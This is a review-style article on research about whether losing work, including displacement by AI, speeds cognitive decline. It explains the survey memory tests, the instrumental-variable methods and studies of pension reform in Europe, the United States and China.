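# Automation, Job Loss and Cognitive Aging in Displaced Workers

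## What cognitive aging is and why losing work might affect it

Cognitive aging is the gradual change in memory, mental speed and reasoning that comes with age. It happens to nearly everyone, though at very different rates, and people have long suspected that work slows it down. If so, people who lose their jobs to automation, and now to artificial intelligence (AI), may decline faster than they would have if they had kept working. No known study tests this directly by following workers displaced by AI and measuring their cognition over several years.

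Evidence on how losing work to AI might affect cognition has to come from people in similar situations. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and others without an ordinary job to see what it implies for a world in which AI does much of the work. Its evidence on cognition comes from retirees, who are an imperfect stand-in for displaced workers (people who lose a job because the employer closes, shrinks or abolishes the post). Retirees tend to be older, usually have a pension and often chose when to stop working. It is also unclear how many older workers AI will displace, because a job full of tasks that AI can do may disappear or may just become more productive (Center for Retirement Research, *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned*, 2026).

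### Normal aging, mild cognitive impairment and dementia

Psychologists divide mental abilities into two broad classes. Fluid ability is the capacity to handle new problems and memory tasks quickly. Crystallized ability is accumulated knowledge, such as vocabulary. According to the review *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020), fluid ability starts to fall in middle age or earlier and then falls faster, even in people with no detectable disease. Crystallized ability grows through middle age and is better preserved afterwards.

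A 60-year-old insurance adjuster may therefore take longer than a 30-year-old colleague to learn a new computer system but still judge a claim better. Lövdén and colleagues suggest that older people often keep up their performance by drawing on what they know. Displacement could then expose an existing decline, because workers who relied on knowledge in their old job need fluid ability to retrain.

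Showing that work changes the rate of cognitive decline is hard because so little predicts that rate. Lövdén and colleagues cite an analysis in which social, genetic, lifestyle and health factors together accounted for 81% of the differences between older people in their level of ability, but only 16% of the differences in how fast that ability changed.

Mild cognitive impairment is measurable decline beyond what is usual for a person's age, without loss of independence. Dementia is loss of mental ability severe enough to impair daily tasks such as paying bills or running a household. According to Henderson's *Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2017), an information sheet from Stanford University's Alzheimer's research center, both differ in kind from cognitive aging because they result from disease in the brain, and cognitive aging by itself does not lead to dementia. Roughly 6% to 10% of older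 people with mild cognitive impairment develop dementia each year, and doctors later reclassify some of the others as normal.

Lövdén and colleagues distinguish less sharply between dementia and ordinary aging, which they regard as closely related and often hard to separate. They stress that a dementia diagnosis depends on ability falling below the level that daily life requires. Someone who starts at a higher level crosses that threshold later, even if they decline at the same rate as everyone else. On this view, job loss could bring a diagnosis forward by lowering a person's level of ability, without causing any brain disease.

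Losing work could affect cognitive aging well before retirement. *Increasing employment in pre-retirement years slows cognitive decline* (Kouchekinia, Neumark and Bruckner, 2026) reports that meaningful decline is detectable from about age 40 and that more than 32% of American men aged 51 to 64 are not working.

### How surveys measure decline

Most of the evidence comes from large surveys in which the same older people answer questions and take short tests every few years. In the American Health and Retirement Study, an interviewer reads out ten common words (*The relationship between cognitive decline and a genetic predictor of educational attainment* gives hotel, sky and water as examples). The respondent repeats as many as possible straight away and again several minutes later. The word recall score is the sum of the two counts, from 0 to 20.

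People do better on tests they have taken before, which can hide a decline. The American survey therefore rotates four word lists, and, according to *Word Recall*, about eight years pass before anyone hears the same list again. The English survey uses the same four lists, according to *Cognitive health among older adults in the United States and in England*, so researchers can compare the two countries directly.

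In fluency tests, people name as many animals as they can in one minute. The European survey also counts mythical animals, according to the scoring rules in *Validation of a Harmonised, Three-Item Cognitive Screening Instrument*. Numeracy tests use everyday sums. One question in *Understanding Cognitive Deficits in People with Arthritis* is about a £300 sofa in a half-price sale. In another common test, people subtract 7 from 100, then subtract 7 from each result, for five subtractions in total.

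Researchers disagree about what some of these tests measure. Lövdén and colleagues classify memory as a fluid ability, whereas *Resource or crisis?* (2025) follows earlier work in using word recall to measure crystallized ability. It is therefore safer to compare studies by the test they used than by the type of ability it is said to measure.

Researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are, so that they can compare results from tests with different scales. For comparison, Lövdén and colleagues calculate that five extra years of education are associated with a score 0.2 to 0.4 SD higher, or about 3 to 6 IQ points.

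A lower score does not establish that someone has dementia. Researchers using the American survey often combine word recall, the subtraction test and counting backwards into a scale from 0 to 27. *Associations of perceived neighborhood factors and Alzheimer's disease polygenic score with cognition* (2025) describes a scheme that classifies scores of 12 or more as normal, 7 to 11 as impaired without dementia, and 6 or less as dementia. Someone whose score falls from 12 to 11 between interviews because they recalled one fewer word moves from normal to impaired. A doctor diagnosing dementia needs evidence of trouble in daily life, preferably from a relative, and may need several examinations over 6 to 12 months.

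Medical records are also an imperfect measure of cognitive decline. Coe, Arp and White (2025), in *Retirement and Cognitive Function in Later Life*, warn that physicians overlook many mild cases, and that people with little education or little contact with health care are especially likely to go undiagnosed. Where health insurance comes with the job, displaced workers may well be among them, so a study that relied on diagnoses could understate their decline. Coe and colleagues reviewed 42 studies of retirement and cognition, of which 38 used test scores and only five used a diagnosis of dementia. They reasonably ask what the differences in score mean for a person's ability to live independently.

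### How losing a job could affect the mind

The most discussed explanation is the loss of mental stimulation. Coe and colleagues estimate that a job takes up nearly a third of the average adult's waking hours. The thinking it demands ends with the job. How much stimulation a person loses depends partly on the kind of work. Hicken, DeAngelis and colleagues (2026) report in *The social environment and cognitive aging over the life course* that people who do complex work with other people have lower odds of cognitive decline and dementia, while the evidence for complex work with data or machines is weaker or mixed. The loss also depends on what fills the time. Someone leaving a tedious desk job may find more stimulating ways to spend the day, though Coe and colleagues report that Americans aged 65 to 74 watch nearly four hours of television on an average weekday.

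It is uncertain whether losing work affects cognitive aging by reducing social contact. Chan and colleagues found European studies in which unemployed people saw friends and family as often as other people did, and sometimes more often. Where they did drop out of clubs and outings, lack of money seemed to explain much of it. Hicken and colleagues report that people with wide networks spanning different social groups tend to have better cognitive function, and that retirement mainly removes looser ties of this kind. Both findings could hold if laid-off workers keep their friends but lose acquaintances. Even then, people with better cognitive function may simply be better at maintaining wide networks, rather than benefiting from them.

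Lower income can itself do harm, because it brings chronic financial stress and can make medical care or a healthy neighbourhood unaffordable. In a study of unemployed Australians that Chan and colleagues cite, financial strain predicted wellbeing more strongly than the loss of status, daily structure or shared purpose did.

Job loss may also affect cognition by harming mental health. Chan and colleagues reasonably conclude from studies of mass layoffs and plant closures that unemployment damages mental health, and depression and anxiety are associated with a higher risk of cognitive impairment. Some of this damage may be temporary. Henderson lists depression among the treatable conditions that doctors should look for in patients whose memory seems to be declining, so a low cognitive test score soon after a layoff may partly reflect low mood. The strain can also begin while the person is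 still employed. Beidelman, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectories of late-life job insecurity and labor force participation*, cite evidence that workers who think they may lose their jobs have poorer memory.

Losing work could improve or worsen health habits. Hicken and colleagues note that socially isolated people more often smoke, drink, sleep badly and are inactive. But office work also involves a lot of sitting, so leaving it could make some people more active. Coe and colleagues cite an estimate that more than one in five dementia cases in the United States and Europe are linked to physical inactivity.

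Some jobs are bad for the brain, and leaving one may help. Metalworkers can absorb heavy metals that accumulate in brain tissue, night shifts disturb sleep, and workers who face heavy demands with little control tend to have poorer cognition. Hicken and colleagues point to evidence that retirement can benefit cognition when the work was physically demanding. Earlier automation removed many such jobs. AI reaches further into desk work, which does less physical harm, so the people it displaces probably benefit less from leaving.

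A retiree with a pension loses the stimulation of work but avoids most of the financial loss and shock. A displaced worker may suffer all three, but may also find another job, which retirees usually do not want. Estimates from retirement studies could therefore be too low or too high for displaced workers.

### A single drop or a faster decline

According to the use-it-or-lose-it hypothesis, mental abilities decline faster when people exercise them less. In *The impact of retirement on age related cognitive decline*, Meng, Nexø and Borg (2017) reason that, if so, people in mentally demanding jobs should decline more slowly during their careers than people in undemanding ones. Once both groups stop working, their days become more alike, so their rates of decline should too. Decline should therefore speed up more for people leaving demanding jobs. By the same logic, an analyst who is displaced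 is at greater risk of faster decline than a packer who is.

Cognitive reserve is the capacity, built up by education and experience, to function well despite damage to the brain. Meng and colleagues take the theory to mean that people with more reserve start higher but decline at the same rate as everyone else, so they reach the point of impairment later. Stopping work doesn't change anyone's rate of decline on this reading. Coe and colleagues instead expect people from demanding occupations to decline more slowly in retirement or to have a lower risk of dementia. Evidence that retired professionals decline more slowly would therefore support the theory as Coe and colleagues read it, but contradict Meng and colleagues' version. Job loss could still do harm by cutting short the experience that builds reserve, which is mainly a concern for people displaced in mid-career.

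Research on education and leisure mostly finds differences in people's level of cognitive ability rather than in how fast it declines. Lövdén and colleagues conclude that people with more schooling score higher throughout adulthood but decline at practically the same speed as others. Gow, Avlund and Mortensen reached a similar conclusion about leisure activity in old age in *Leisure activity associated with cognitive ability level, but not cognitive change*. *Cognitively Stimulating Activities* covers four long-running studies, the longest spanning 21 years. In these studies, being mentally active earlier in life did not predict slower decline later, but when people's activity changed, their scores changed with it.

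If work has the same effect as these activities, years in a demanding job will not shield a displaced worker, and any loss should appear soon after the job ends. It might also fade if the person became active again. (Some of those people may have given up their activities because their minds were already slowing, in which case the studies show much less.)

A hypothetical example shows why the timing matters. Suppose a worker's word recall score falls by 0.1 words a year and is 3 words above the level at which daily life becomes difficult. Without job loss, the worker reaches that level in 30 years. If job loss lowers the score by half a word at once but doesn't change the yearly decline, the worker reaches it in 25 years. If job loss instead raises the yearly decline to 0.15 words, the worker reaches it in 20 years. The faster decline is therefore worse, but a researcher who tested the worker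 two years after the layoff would find that job loss had lowered the score by 0.5 words in the case of the single drop and by 0.1 in the case of the faster decline, and would wrongly conclude that the single drop was worse.

Existing research is weakest on how cognitive scores change in the years after retirement. The most rigorous studies in Coe and colleagues' review usually estimated a single change at or soon after retirement, and very few tracked scores beyond that.

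### Did the decline come before the job loss?

People whose memory is failing may lose their jobs because of it. This reverse causation can make unemployment look harmful to cognition even if it has no effect. Lövdén and colleagues point out that the decline leading to a dementia diagnosis can begin years or even decades earlier, so almost any sample of older adults includes some people in its early stages. These people might make more mistakes at work, struggle with new software, or retire early without quite knowing why. By the time researchers survey them, they may be out of work and score poorly on cognitive tests. According to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Can leaving the workforce early lead to cognitive decline?* (2026), Kouchekinia, Neumark and Bruckner set out to learn whether leaving work or cognitive decline comes first.

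A third factor can also be misleading. If people with less schooling leave work earlier and score lower on memory tests, leaving work early will be correlated with lower scores even if neither affects the other.

Researchers with only survey histories can reduce these problems. Beidelman and colleagues compared Americans' employment records from 1998 to 2014 with their test scores in 2016, adjusting for education and first cognitive score. They repeated the analysis using employment records only up to 2012, and then only up to 2010, so that a decline just before the test could not explain the result. They also reran it without people who showed signs of impairment or disability at the start. These checks are sensible, but they miss any decline too small to show up on a short test, such as a list of ten words, and an employer may notice such a decline first.

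A study's method seems to affect its findings. In Coe and colleagues' review, studies that accounted for the two-way link between health and retirement, and controlled for factors such as education and gender, were more likely to report no significant effect.

### The instrumental variable

Economists try to avoid reverse causation by using an instrumental variable, an outside influence that affects cognition only by changing whether people work. The usual choice is the age at which people can claim a state pension, as in Rohwedder and Willis's 2010 study, "Mental Retirement." Governments don't base that age on individual workers' memory, so a difference in scores caused by the pension rule cannot be the result of forgetful people leaving work early.

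Take two invented countries. In country A the pension starts at 60, and 70% of people in their early sixties are retired. In country B it starts at 65, and 30% of the same age group are retired. The average word recall score is 9.6 in A and 10.0 in B. The estimate is the gap in scores divided by the gap in retirement:

(9.6 − 10.0) / (0.70 − 0.30) = −0.4 / 0.4 = −1 word per person retired

The division is needed because most people's working status is the same in both countries. For every 100 people, country A has 40 more retirees and a combined score 40 words lower. If retirement explains the whole gap, those 40 people account for an average of one word each.

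This estimate is correct only if the two countries don't differ in anything else that affects memory and the pension rule affects memory only through retirement. Suppose people in country A had less schooling and would have scored 0.2 words lower anyway. Then retirement explains only half the gap, and the true effect is −0.2 / 0.4, a loss of half a word. The method magnifies such errors more when the instrument is weak. If the pension rule had changed retirement by only 10 percentage points, the same unnoticed difference of 0.2 words would have added a false effect of two words.

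The estimate also applies to only part of the population. Assuming that an earlier pension makes nobody work longer, 30 people in every 100 in the example would be retired under either country's rules, and 30 would be working under either. The loss of one word is the average effect on the other 40, who retire if the pension comes at 60 and keep working if it comes at 65. Economists call this a local average treatment effect, the effect on only those people whose behaviour the instrument changed. It doesn't measure the effect on someone whose employer eliminates their job at 52.

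Of the eleven studies in Coe and colleagues' review that used an instrumental variable, nine relied mainly on pension ages. One used employers' offers of early retirement, and one used an old Irish rule that made women give up work when they married. *Does Employment Slow Cognitive Decline?* (Kouchekinia, Neumark and Bruckner, 2026) uses falls in local demand for labour, which are closer to what displaced workers experience. Its estimate applies to people whose employment depends on the local job market. It also requires the more fragile assumption that local demand affects cognition only through employment. A local slump can also lower house prices, strain families and close clinics, any of which might affect the memory of people who kept their jobs.

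## Studies that use pension rules to measure the effect of retirement

Economists know more about how retirement affects cognition than about how layoffs do, because pension rules give people a reason to stop working that is unrelated to their memory. The first large estimate of cognitive loss based on these rules was surprisingly high. Later studies addressed its main flaw and mostly found smaller losses, and some groups seem to benefit from retiring.

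### The first estimate

In *Mental Retirement*, Rohwedder and Willis (2009) combined 2004 surveys that gave the same word recall test in the United States, England and 11 other European countries. They first compared national averages. In the United States and Denmark, the employment rate of men in their early sixties was 30% to 35% lower than that of men in their early fifties, while in France and Austria it was 80% to 90% lower. People in their early sixties also recalled fewer words than people in their early fifties, and this gap was about twice as large in the countries where people retired early.

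Rohwedder and Willis then compared individuals aged 60 to 64, the ages at which pension rules differ most between countries. Their instrument was whether a person had reached the age for an early or a full state pension. The calculation is easiest to follow with country averages. Where the share of people who could claim an early pension was 10 percentage points higher, the share not working was 5.23 points higher and the average word recall score was 0.36 words lower. Dividing one gap by the other gives the estimate:

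−0.36 / 0.0523 = −6.9 words per person not working

The same calculation with the full pension age gives a loss of 4.8 words. When both pension ages were used with individual data, the loss was 4.7 words. The average score was just under 10 and the standard deviation was 3.3, so this loss is about 1.4 standard deviations.

Rohwedder and Willis's estimate is hard to believe as the effect of leaving a job. They cite research in which fluid ability falls by about 0.8 SD between the ages of 20 and 60. On their estimate, the decline from being out of work in one's early sixties is nearly twice as large as the decline over those 40 years. They accept that the effect is very large, but point out that retirement changes daily life far more than the crosswords and card games in earlier research on mental exercise, and that some people in the sample had been retired for many years.

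Rohwedder and Willis also counted everyone without paid work as retired, including people who had never had a job. Their estimate therefore mixes recent retirees with people who had gone decades without paid work.

The loss stayed between 4.3 and 5.7 words in several other versions of the analysis, which changed the age range and added the number of years to or since pension age. Every version compares the same 13 countries, so all of them would be wrong in the same direction if people in early-pension countries had worse memories for some other reason.

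### Slowing down before retirement

Rohwedder and Willis offer two explanations for the loss. The familiar one is that a retiree's day is less stimulating than a worker's. The other is that people who expect to retire soon stop exercising their minds while they are still working.

The argument comes from the economics of training. Learning something new takes effort now and brings benefits over the years a person has left to work. A 50-year-old American who expects to work until 65 has 15 years to benefit, whereas an Italian of the same age who expects to retire at 57 has seven. Suppose that mastering a new system takes effort worth $5,000 to the worker and raises pay by $500 a year. The American would earn an extra $7,500 before retiring and the Italian $3,500, so only the American has reason to learn it. If the Italian decides against learning in many such cases, the job becomes less demanding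 long before it ends. Rohwedder and Willis call this the "on-the-job" retirement effect, and acknowledge that their method can't separate it from the effect of retirement itself.

The idea also undermines their estimate. If an early pension weakens the memory of people who are still working, it affects memory other than through retirement, and the calculation wrongly counts those workers' loss as an effect of retirement.

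The same reasoning could apply to a claims clerk who expects AI to take over the job within three years. The clerk would have little reason to learn the employer's next system, so the clerk's mental activity might fall well before any layoff. But unlike a retiree, the clerk will probably need new skills to find another job, so the threat could instead increase mental activity. Studies of pensions can't show which response is more common.

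### The schooling objection

Bingley and Martinello (2013), in *Mental Retirement and Schooling*, objected that Rohwedder and Willis had not allowed for differences in schooling between countries. Countries with early pensions also had less schooling, and people with less schooling score lower on memory tests in old age. Scores would therefore have been lower in those countries even if everyone had kept working. According to the review by Coe and colleagues, leaving out education biased Rohwedder and Willis's result heavily towards finding a cognitive loss.

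Their own country averages show how the error grows. Compare a country where nobody aged 60 to 64 can claim an early pension with one where everybody can. On their figures, the average score is 3.6 words lower in the second country and the share of people not working is 52.3 percentage points higher. Now suppose that people there also had four years less schooling. At the upper end of the range that Lövdén and colleagues give for the benefit of education, this would lower the average score by about one word. Only the other 2.6 words could then be due to retirement:

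−2.6 / 0.523 = −5.0 words per person not working

A schooling gap worth one word has inflated the estimate by 1.9 words, from 5.0 to 6.9.

Four years is a generous guess, and even then schooling doesn't explain everything in this example. But countries where older people had little schooling probably also differed in childhood poverty and health, and the division magnifies those differences just as much. Rohwedder and Willis partly anticipated the problem, citing evidence that differences in the make-up of European populations explained very little of the variation in disability or retirement rates. However, this evidence did not concern memory, which schooling influences much more directly.

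Coe and Zamarro used the same European survey and also relied on pension ages, but they controlled for education and family structure and excluded people with certain illnesses. Coe and colleagues report that this study found no significant effect of retirement on cognition. Rohwedder and Willis responded to an early version by arguing that it had isolated the immediate effect of retiring, while the harm might take years to build up. Both could be right if retirement causes little immediate loss but a faster decline afterwards, though a single survey from 2004 could not settle the matter.

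### Following the same people over time

*Does retirement affect cognitive functioning?* (Bonsang, Adam and Perelman, 2012) used repeated interviews with older Americans to compare each person's scores with their own earlier scores. This largely removes the schooling problem, because a 62-year-old's schooling is the same as it was at 58. The comparison could still mislead if people with less schooling declined faster, but Lövdén and colleagues found that they decline at almost the same rate. Bonsang and colleagues used the age of eligibility for Social Security, the American state pension, as their instrument and found a significant loss in scores. Coe and colleagues add that most of the loss came shortly after retirement.

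Studies of a single country have a different problem, because everyone there becomes eligible for a pension at about the same age and researchers must separate the effect of retiring at 62 from the effect of being 62. Mazzonna and Peracchi did this by using changes that European governments made to their pension laws in the 1990s, which gave different generations in the same country different pension ages. They also accounted for education, dropout from the survey and practice at the tests. In their 2012 study, cognitive decline sped up after retirement. In *Unhealthy Retirement?* (2017), they put the loss at 6% of a standard deviation for each year retired, according to Coe and colleagues.

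Mazzonna and Peracchi found that people leaving very physically demanding jobs instead saw their cognitive scores rise by half an SD as soon as they retired. If they then lost 6% of an SD a year like everyone else, the gain would disappear in about eight years. A warehouse worker replaced by a robot might benefit in the same way, but only if the next job is less physically demanding.

Schmitz and Westphal (2021), in *The dynamic and heterogeneous effects of retirement on cognitive decline*, tracked people for up to ten years after retirement, using data from 21 countries in continental Europe as well as England and the United States. They separated the effect of retirement from differences between people who are keen to stop working and people who are reluctant. They found considerable cognitive losses overall, but these fell on people who retired later, while those who retired as early as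 they could were unaffected.

This is one of the most useful results for judging layoffs. People who retire at the first opportunity may dislike their jobs or have better things to do, while those who stay on presumably get something from working. Most displaced workers had not planned to leave, so they are probably more like those who stay on. If so, an average over all retirees would understate what displaced workers lose.

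Researchers without an instrument, such as a pension rule, have compared people before and after retirement. According to HealthDay's *Decline in Cognitive Functioning After Retirement Varies by Race, Sex*, Andel and colleagues followed 2,226 Black and White Americans for an average of seven years. Their cognitive scores were stable before retirement and fell significantly afterwards. Xue and colleagues (2018) used data from Whitehall II, a long-running study of British civil servants. Memory for words declined 38% faster after retirement than before, even after they adjusted for age, but reasoning and verbal fluency did not decline significantly faster.

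Comparisons of cognitive scores before and after retirement are weaker evidence than they appear. Cognitive decline speeds up with age anyway, so a researcher has to guess how fast people would have declined had they stayed at work. Scores may also be stable before retirement because people need to be reasonably well to keep a job. A stroke can push someone into retirement and lower their scores in the same month.

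Hale, Bijlsma and Lorenti (2021) instead used survey histories of older Americans to simulate later retirement in *Does postponing retirement affect cognitive function?* They found that people's cognition would have been better if they had retired later. Like other work based on survey histories, the simulation can't account for a decline too slight for the survey to detect, so it may overstate the benefit of later retirement.

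Nearly all of these studies rely heavily on tests of memory for words, which may make retirement look more harmful than it is. In *Retirement and cognitive development*, retirees' processing speed fell faster than that of people who stayed at work, but their cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or rules, fell more slowly. Each effect was about as large as that of a five- or six-year difference in age, and the benefit to flexibility seemed to last for at least six years. Whether retirement appeared harmful or beneficial therefore depended on which ability was tested.

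### Differences by type of job

American employers sometimes offer older staff a cash bonus or a better pension for leaving within a few weeks or months. Coe, von Gaudecker and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Retirement on Cognitive Functioning*, used these offers as their instrument in a study of men under 80. The law stops employers from aiming the offers at individuals, so a firm can't reserve them for workers whose memory is failing. In the data, men's earlier cognition did not predict who received an offer. About 19% of white-collar men and 11% of blue-collar men had received an offer at some point.

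For white-collar men, ten extra years of retirement lowered the word recall score by an estimated 0.2 words, with a margin of error of about 1.5 words either way, so the result is consistent with a loss of half an SD or a substantial gain. However, ten extra years lowered the men's rating of their own memory by 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

Blue-collar men seemed to benefit from retirement. After ten extra years of it, they recalled 1.5 more words out of ten on the immediate recall test. Coe, von Gaudecker and colleagues suggest that these men's jobs had offered little mental challenge and that retirement offered more. But the gain is implausibly large. White-collar men outscored blue-collar men by only 0.8 words on this test, so a decade of retirement would put the average blue-collar man well ahead of the average white-collar man. When the researchers counted retirement from the end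 of a man's last job instead of from when he described himself as retired, the gain shrank to 0.9 words and was no longer statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that retirement did these men little harm than that it greatly improved their memories.

A much larger European study, *Retirement Effects on Cognitive Functioning* (Arnhold, 2026), suggests a different conclusion. It used data on 25,876 people from 2004 to 2022. Arnhold grouped people by their whole work history from age 15 to 50, including how complex their jobs were and whether they worked full time, whereas most earlier researchers had classified people by their last or longest job. The study used the official retirement age as the instrument and compared each person's scores with their own earlier scores.

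Men who had spent their careers in full-time, less complex jobs lost about 0.5 words when they retired. Men who had moved between simple and complex jobs lost 0.8 or 0.9. Men who had always done complex work lost 0.2, which was too small to distinguish from zero. These differences are consistent with cognitive reserve, but they were only weakly significant. Arnhold also warns that complex jobs may attract people whose minds would have held up well anyway.

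Two groups recalled more words at first. Men who had mostly worked part time recalled 0.9 more words after retiring, perhaps because many were glad to leave poor jobs, but this group included only 186 men. Women with full-time careers in complex jobs recalled 0.4 more words, but that gain disappeared when Arnhold counted only people who had been retired for at least a year.

The longer people stayed retired, the more alike the groups became. In a separate analysis of time since retirement, men with full-time careers lost between 0.09 and 0.15 words a year, and women lost between 0.05 and 0.09. Only the small group of men with part-time careers showed no clear change. Men who had always done complex work lost almost as much each year as men who had always done simple work.

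That result counts against the use-it-or-lose-it hypothesis as Meng and colleagues state it, under which decline should accelerate most in people who leave demanding jobs. Andel and colleagues also found that Americans from complex jobs had better cognition when they retired but declined no faster or slower afterwards than those from simpler jobs. Whitehall II fits the hypothesis better, because senior civil servants' memory declined more slowly than that of junior staff while they were working, but they lost this advantage once they retired. In Japan, by contrast, men from complex careers declined less after retirement, according to Coe and colleagues' account of a study by Kajitani and colleagues.

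These findings don't support a confident claim that displacement would harm analysts more than packers. The most consistent difference is between physically demanding jobs and other jobs, but Coe and colleagues identified two studies that found no benefit from leaving physical work.

### Differences between men and women

Findings on differences between men and women conflict even more. Andel and colleagues found that the decline after retirement was twice as large in men as in women. The yearly losses Arnhold found are also somewhat larger for men, and in an Australian study by Atalay and colleagues, only men had a significant loss. But Oi (2019), using American pension ages, found a significant loss in overall cognition only among women, although memory declined in both sexes. In urban China, Lei and Liu (2018) found that retirement helped men and harmed women.

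Coe and colleagues doubt that biology explains any of these differences between men and women. A more likely reason is that men and women retire from different jobs and do different things afterwards. In generations where fewer women had paid work, those who did were also an unusual group, and this group differs between countries. The contradictory results fit that explanation and give little reason to expect women displaced by AI to decline faster or more slowly than men.

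### A new pension in rural China

Almost all the studies come from rich countries with long-established pensions. China introduced a pension for rural residents in 2009 and extended it gradually over the next four years. *Pension Policies, Retirement and Human Capital Depreciation in Late Adulthood* (Nikolov and Adelman, 2020) used the gaps in its rollout to study people aged 60 and over.

The method compares changes in word recall between communities with and without the new pension, and between people over 60 and younger people. Suppose that in communities with the pension, the average score falls by 0.6 words among people over 60 and by 0.2 among younger people, a difference of 0.4 words. In communities still without the pension, the falls are 0.4 and 0.2, a difference of 0.2 words. This second difference is the effect of age alone, so the remaining 0.2 words are the effect of the pension.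 A bad harvest that affected everyone in a village would cancel out, and so would any faster decline that is normal after 60.

Nikolov and Adelman found that about four years of access to the pension lowered word recall by 12% of a standard deviation, or about 5% of the average score. The largest effect was on delayed recall. Women seemed to lose more than men, but the difference could have been due to chance.

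The pension also led people to sleep and eat better, but to volunteer less and take part in fewer social and mentally stimulating activities. Nikolov and Adelman reasonably suggest that the loss of activity outweighed the healthier habits. Lack of money is an unlikely explanation, because the pension gave people more money.

The 12% figure is an average over everyone with access to the pension, including people who kept working as before. If only some of them worked less, their average loss must have been more than 12%, unless the pension affected memory in some other way. The study is also less relevant to AI displacement than most, because people in rural China do very different work from the office staff most exposed to AI.

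### The German reform

The most informative recent study, *Retirement and cognitive abilities* (Bergschneider, Kottmann and colleagues, 2026), used a German reform that raised the earliest retirement age for women born after 1951 from 60 to 63. A woman born in December 1951 could therefore retire three years earlier than one born in January 1952.

This is a far better comparison than one between France and Denmark. Women born a few weeks apart grew up in the same country and went to the same kinds of school, so the schooling objection hardly applies. They were also almost the same age when researchers tested them, at 63 to 67. The rule affected when they retired but should have affected little else.

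After allowing for women who did not retire as soon as the rules let them, Bergschneider and colleagues estimated a loss of about 13% of a standard deviation per year retired on tests of fluid ability. The women took tests of word recall and fluency, and the Stroop test, which measures how well someone can suppress an automatic response. In the Stroop test, people see the name of one colour printed in another and must say the colour of the ink instead of reading the word.

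A loss of 13% of an SD a year is large. It would be about 0.4 words on the usual word recall score, and three years of it would cancel the whole benefit that Lövdén and colleagues associate with five extra years of education. The estimate can't simply be extended to ten years, because the reform shifted retirement by three years at most and the women were no older than 67. The study doesn't show whether the loss continues at the same rate, levels off or fades.

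The study found no clear change in crystallized ability, as one would expect if retirement affects quick thinking but not accumulated knowledge. The evidence is not strong, however. An earlier version, *Effects of retirement on cognitive functioning* (2024), reported a loss in crystallized ability of 6% of an SD a year, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The study therefore does not rule out a loss of knowledge.

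The team also checked health insurance records and found that extra years in retirement did not make a diagnosis of a cognitive disorder more likely. This is only mildly reassuring, because dementia is rare among women in their mid-sixties and doctors often miss milder problems. A loss of 13% of an SD would leave most women well within the normal range, where doctors would have no reason to refer them to a specialist.

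Retired women had fewer recorded cases of high blood pressure, depression and sleep problems, all of which raise the risk of dementia. Some of this difference may exist only because working women saw doctors more often, since German employees generally need a doctor's certificate for longer sick leave and retirees do not. Still, there was no sign that retirement made the women ill.

Bergschneider and colleagues conclude that poor health does not explain the fall in scores and that a loss of mental engagement might. The Chinese results strengthen this argument, since people there also slept better but remembered less. However, the German study did not measure engagement directly. Retired women may also be out of practice at concentrating under time pressure. If so, their scores could recover quickly with a new job or a demanding hobby, and the loss would matter much less.

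The women whose retirement the reform changed were not typical of all workers. Only women with a strong employment record qualified for the early pension, and Geyer, Lorenz and colleagues argue that this requirement selected healthy workers into early retirement. Geyer and colleagues found that older women in demanding jobs did not move into unemployment or onto disability pensions when the early pension disappeared. This makes it more likely that the German study compares retirement with work rather than with being out of work for another reason.

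The German estimate applies to women who would have retired before 63 if the law had let them, but Schmitz and Westphal, who also worked on the German study, had earlier found that people who retire as early as possible suffer no loss. German women may differ from early retirees elsewhere, or the newer tests may detect losses that word recall alone misses. Until someone explains the conflict, it would be unwise to treat 13% as a general rule.

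### How large is the effect?

The estimates are easier to compare as shares of an SD.

| Study | People | Estimated effect of retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Rohwedder and Willis | Aged 60 to 64, 13 countries | Loss of about 140% of an SD in total |
| Mazzonna and Peracchi (2017) | Europeans | Loss of 6% a year, after an immediate gain of 50% for people leaving very physical jobs |
| Coe, von Gaudecker and colleagues | American men | No clear effect for white-collar men, a gain of about 9% a year in immediate recall for blue-collar men |
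| Nikolov and Adelman | Rural Chinese aged 60 and over | Loss of 12% after about four years of access to a pension |
| Arnhold | European men with full-time careers | Loss of about 3% to 4.5% a year |
| Arnhold | European women | Loss of about 1.5% to 3% a year |
| Bergschneider and colleagues | German women aged 63 to 67 | Loss of about 13% a year on fluid tests |

The first row deserves little weight because of the schooling objection. The other losses range from 1.5% to 13% of an SD per year, and differences in the tests and the people probably account for some of this range. The German study makes the cleanest comparison but covers a narrow group of women over a few years, while Arnhold covers many more people with a weaker design. A reasonable estimate for someone who retires from an ordinary job in their sixties is a loss of a few percent of an SD per year, though the German result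 suggests it could be higher.

Counting studies gives a similar impression. The draft of Coe and colleagues' review covered 42 studies. Of those that treated retirement as a single event, 20 found a significant loss and six found no significant effect. In slides from September 2025, Coe raised the total to 62 studies, of which 28 found that delaying retirement benefits cognition and four did not. In the abstract of the published working paper, Coe and colleagues are more cautious, writing that most studies find either no effect or a negative one.

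The count of 28 to four is limited evidence because many of the studies analyse the same few surveys, so an error in one is likely to recur in others. Researchers also find it easier to publish an effect than the absence of one. Studies of the German and Chinese reforms are stronger evidence of a real loss, since they used different data and methods and still found that memory got worse while sleep improved.

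### How a pension differs from a layoff

Several findings from pension studies suggest that a layoff could be worse than a planned retirement. The German women had fewer diagnoses of depression after they retired, whereas mass layoffs tend to damage mental health. The rural Chinese had more money once their pensions began, but displaced workers usually have less.

Retirees who know the date years ahead can also prepare by joining a choir, arranging to look after grandchildren, or planning to retire at the same time as friends. Workers laid off with a month's notice don't have time to do this. Even the men who took early-retirement offers from employers who wanted them to leave could have refused and kept working.

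Displaced workers may fare better than retirees because they may find another job. If cognitive loss builds up with each year out of work, a 52-year-old who finds a similar job after eight months might lose very little. Pension studies can't confirm this, because they cover people in their sixties. As Kouchekinia and colleagues point out, researchers know much less about whether working in mid-life delays cognitive decline.

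The quality of the next job may also matter. Mizuochi and Raymo (2022) compared different ways of retiring in Japan. According to Coe and colleagues, neither full retirement nor part-time work for a new employer affected cognition, but people who stayed on part time with their old employer did worse. One possible reason is that employers give semi-retired staff less demanding work. If so, a displaced accountant who ends up checking forms could lose some of the same stimulation as one who stops working, and this loss would not appear in employment figures.

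## Studies of people forced out of work before retirement age

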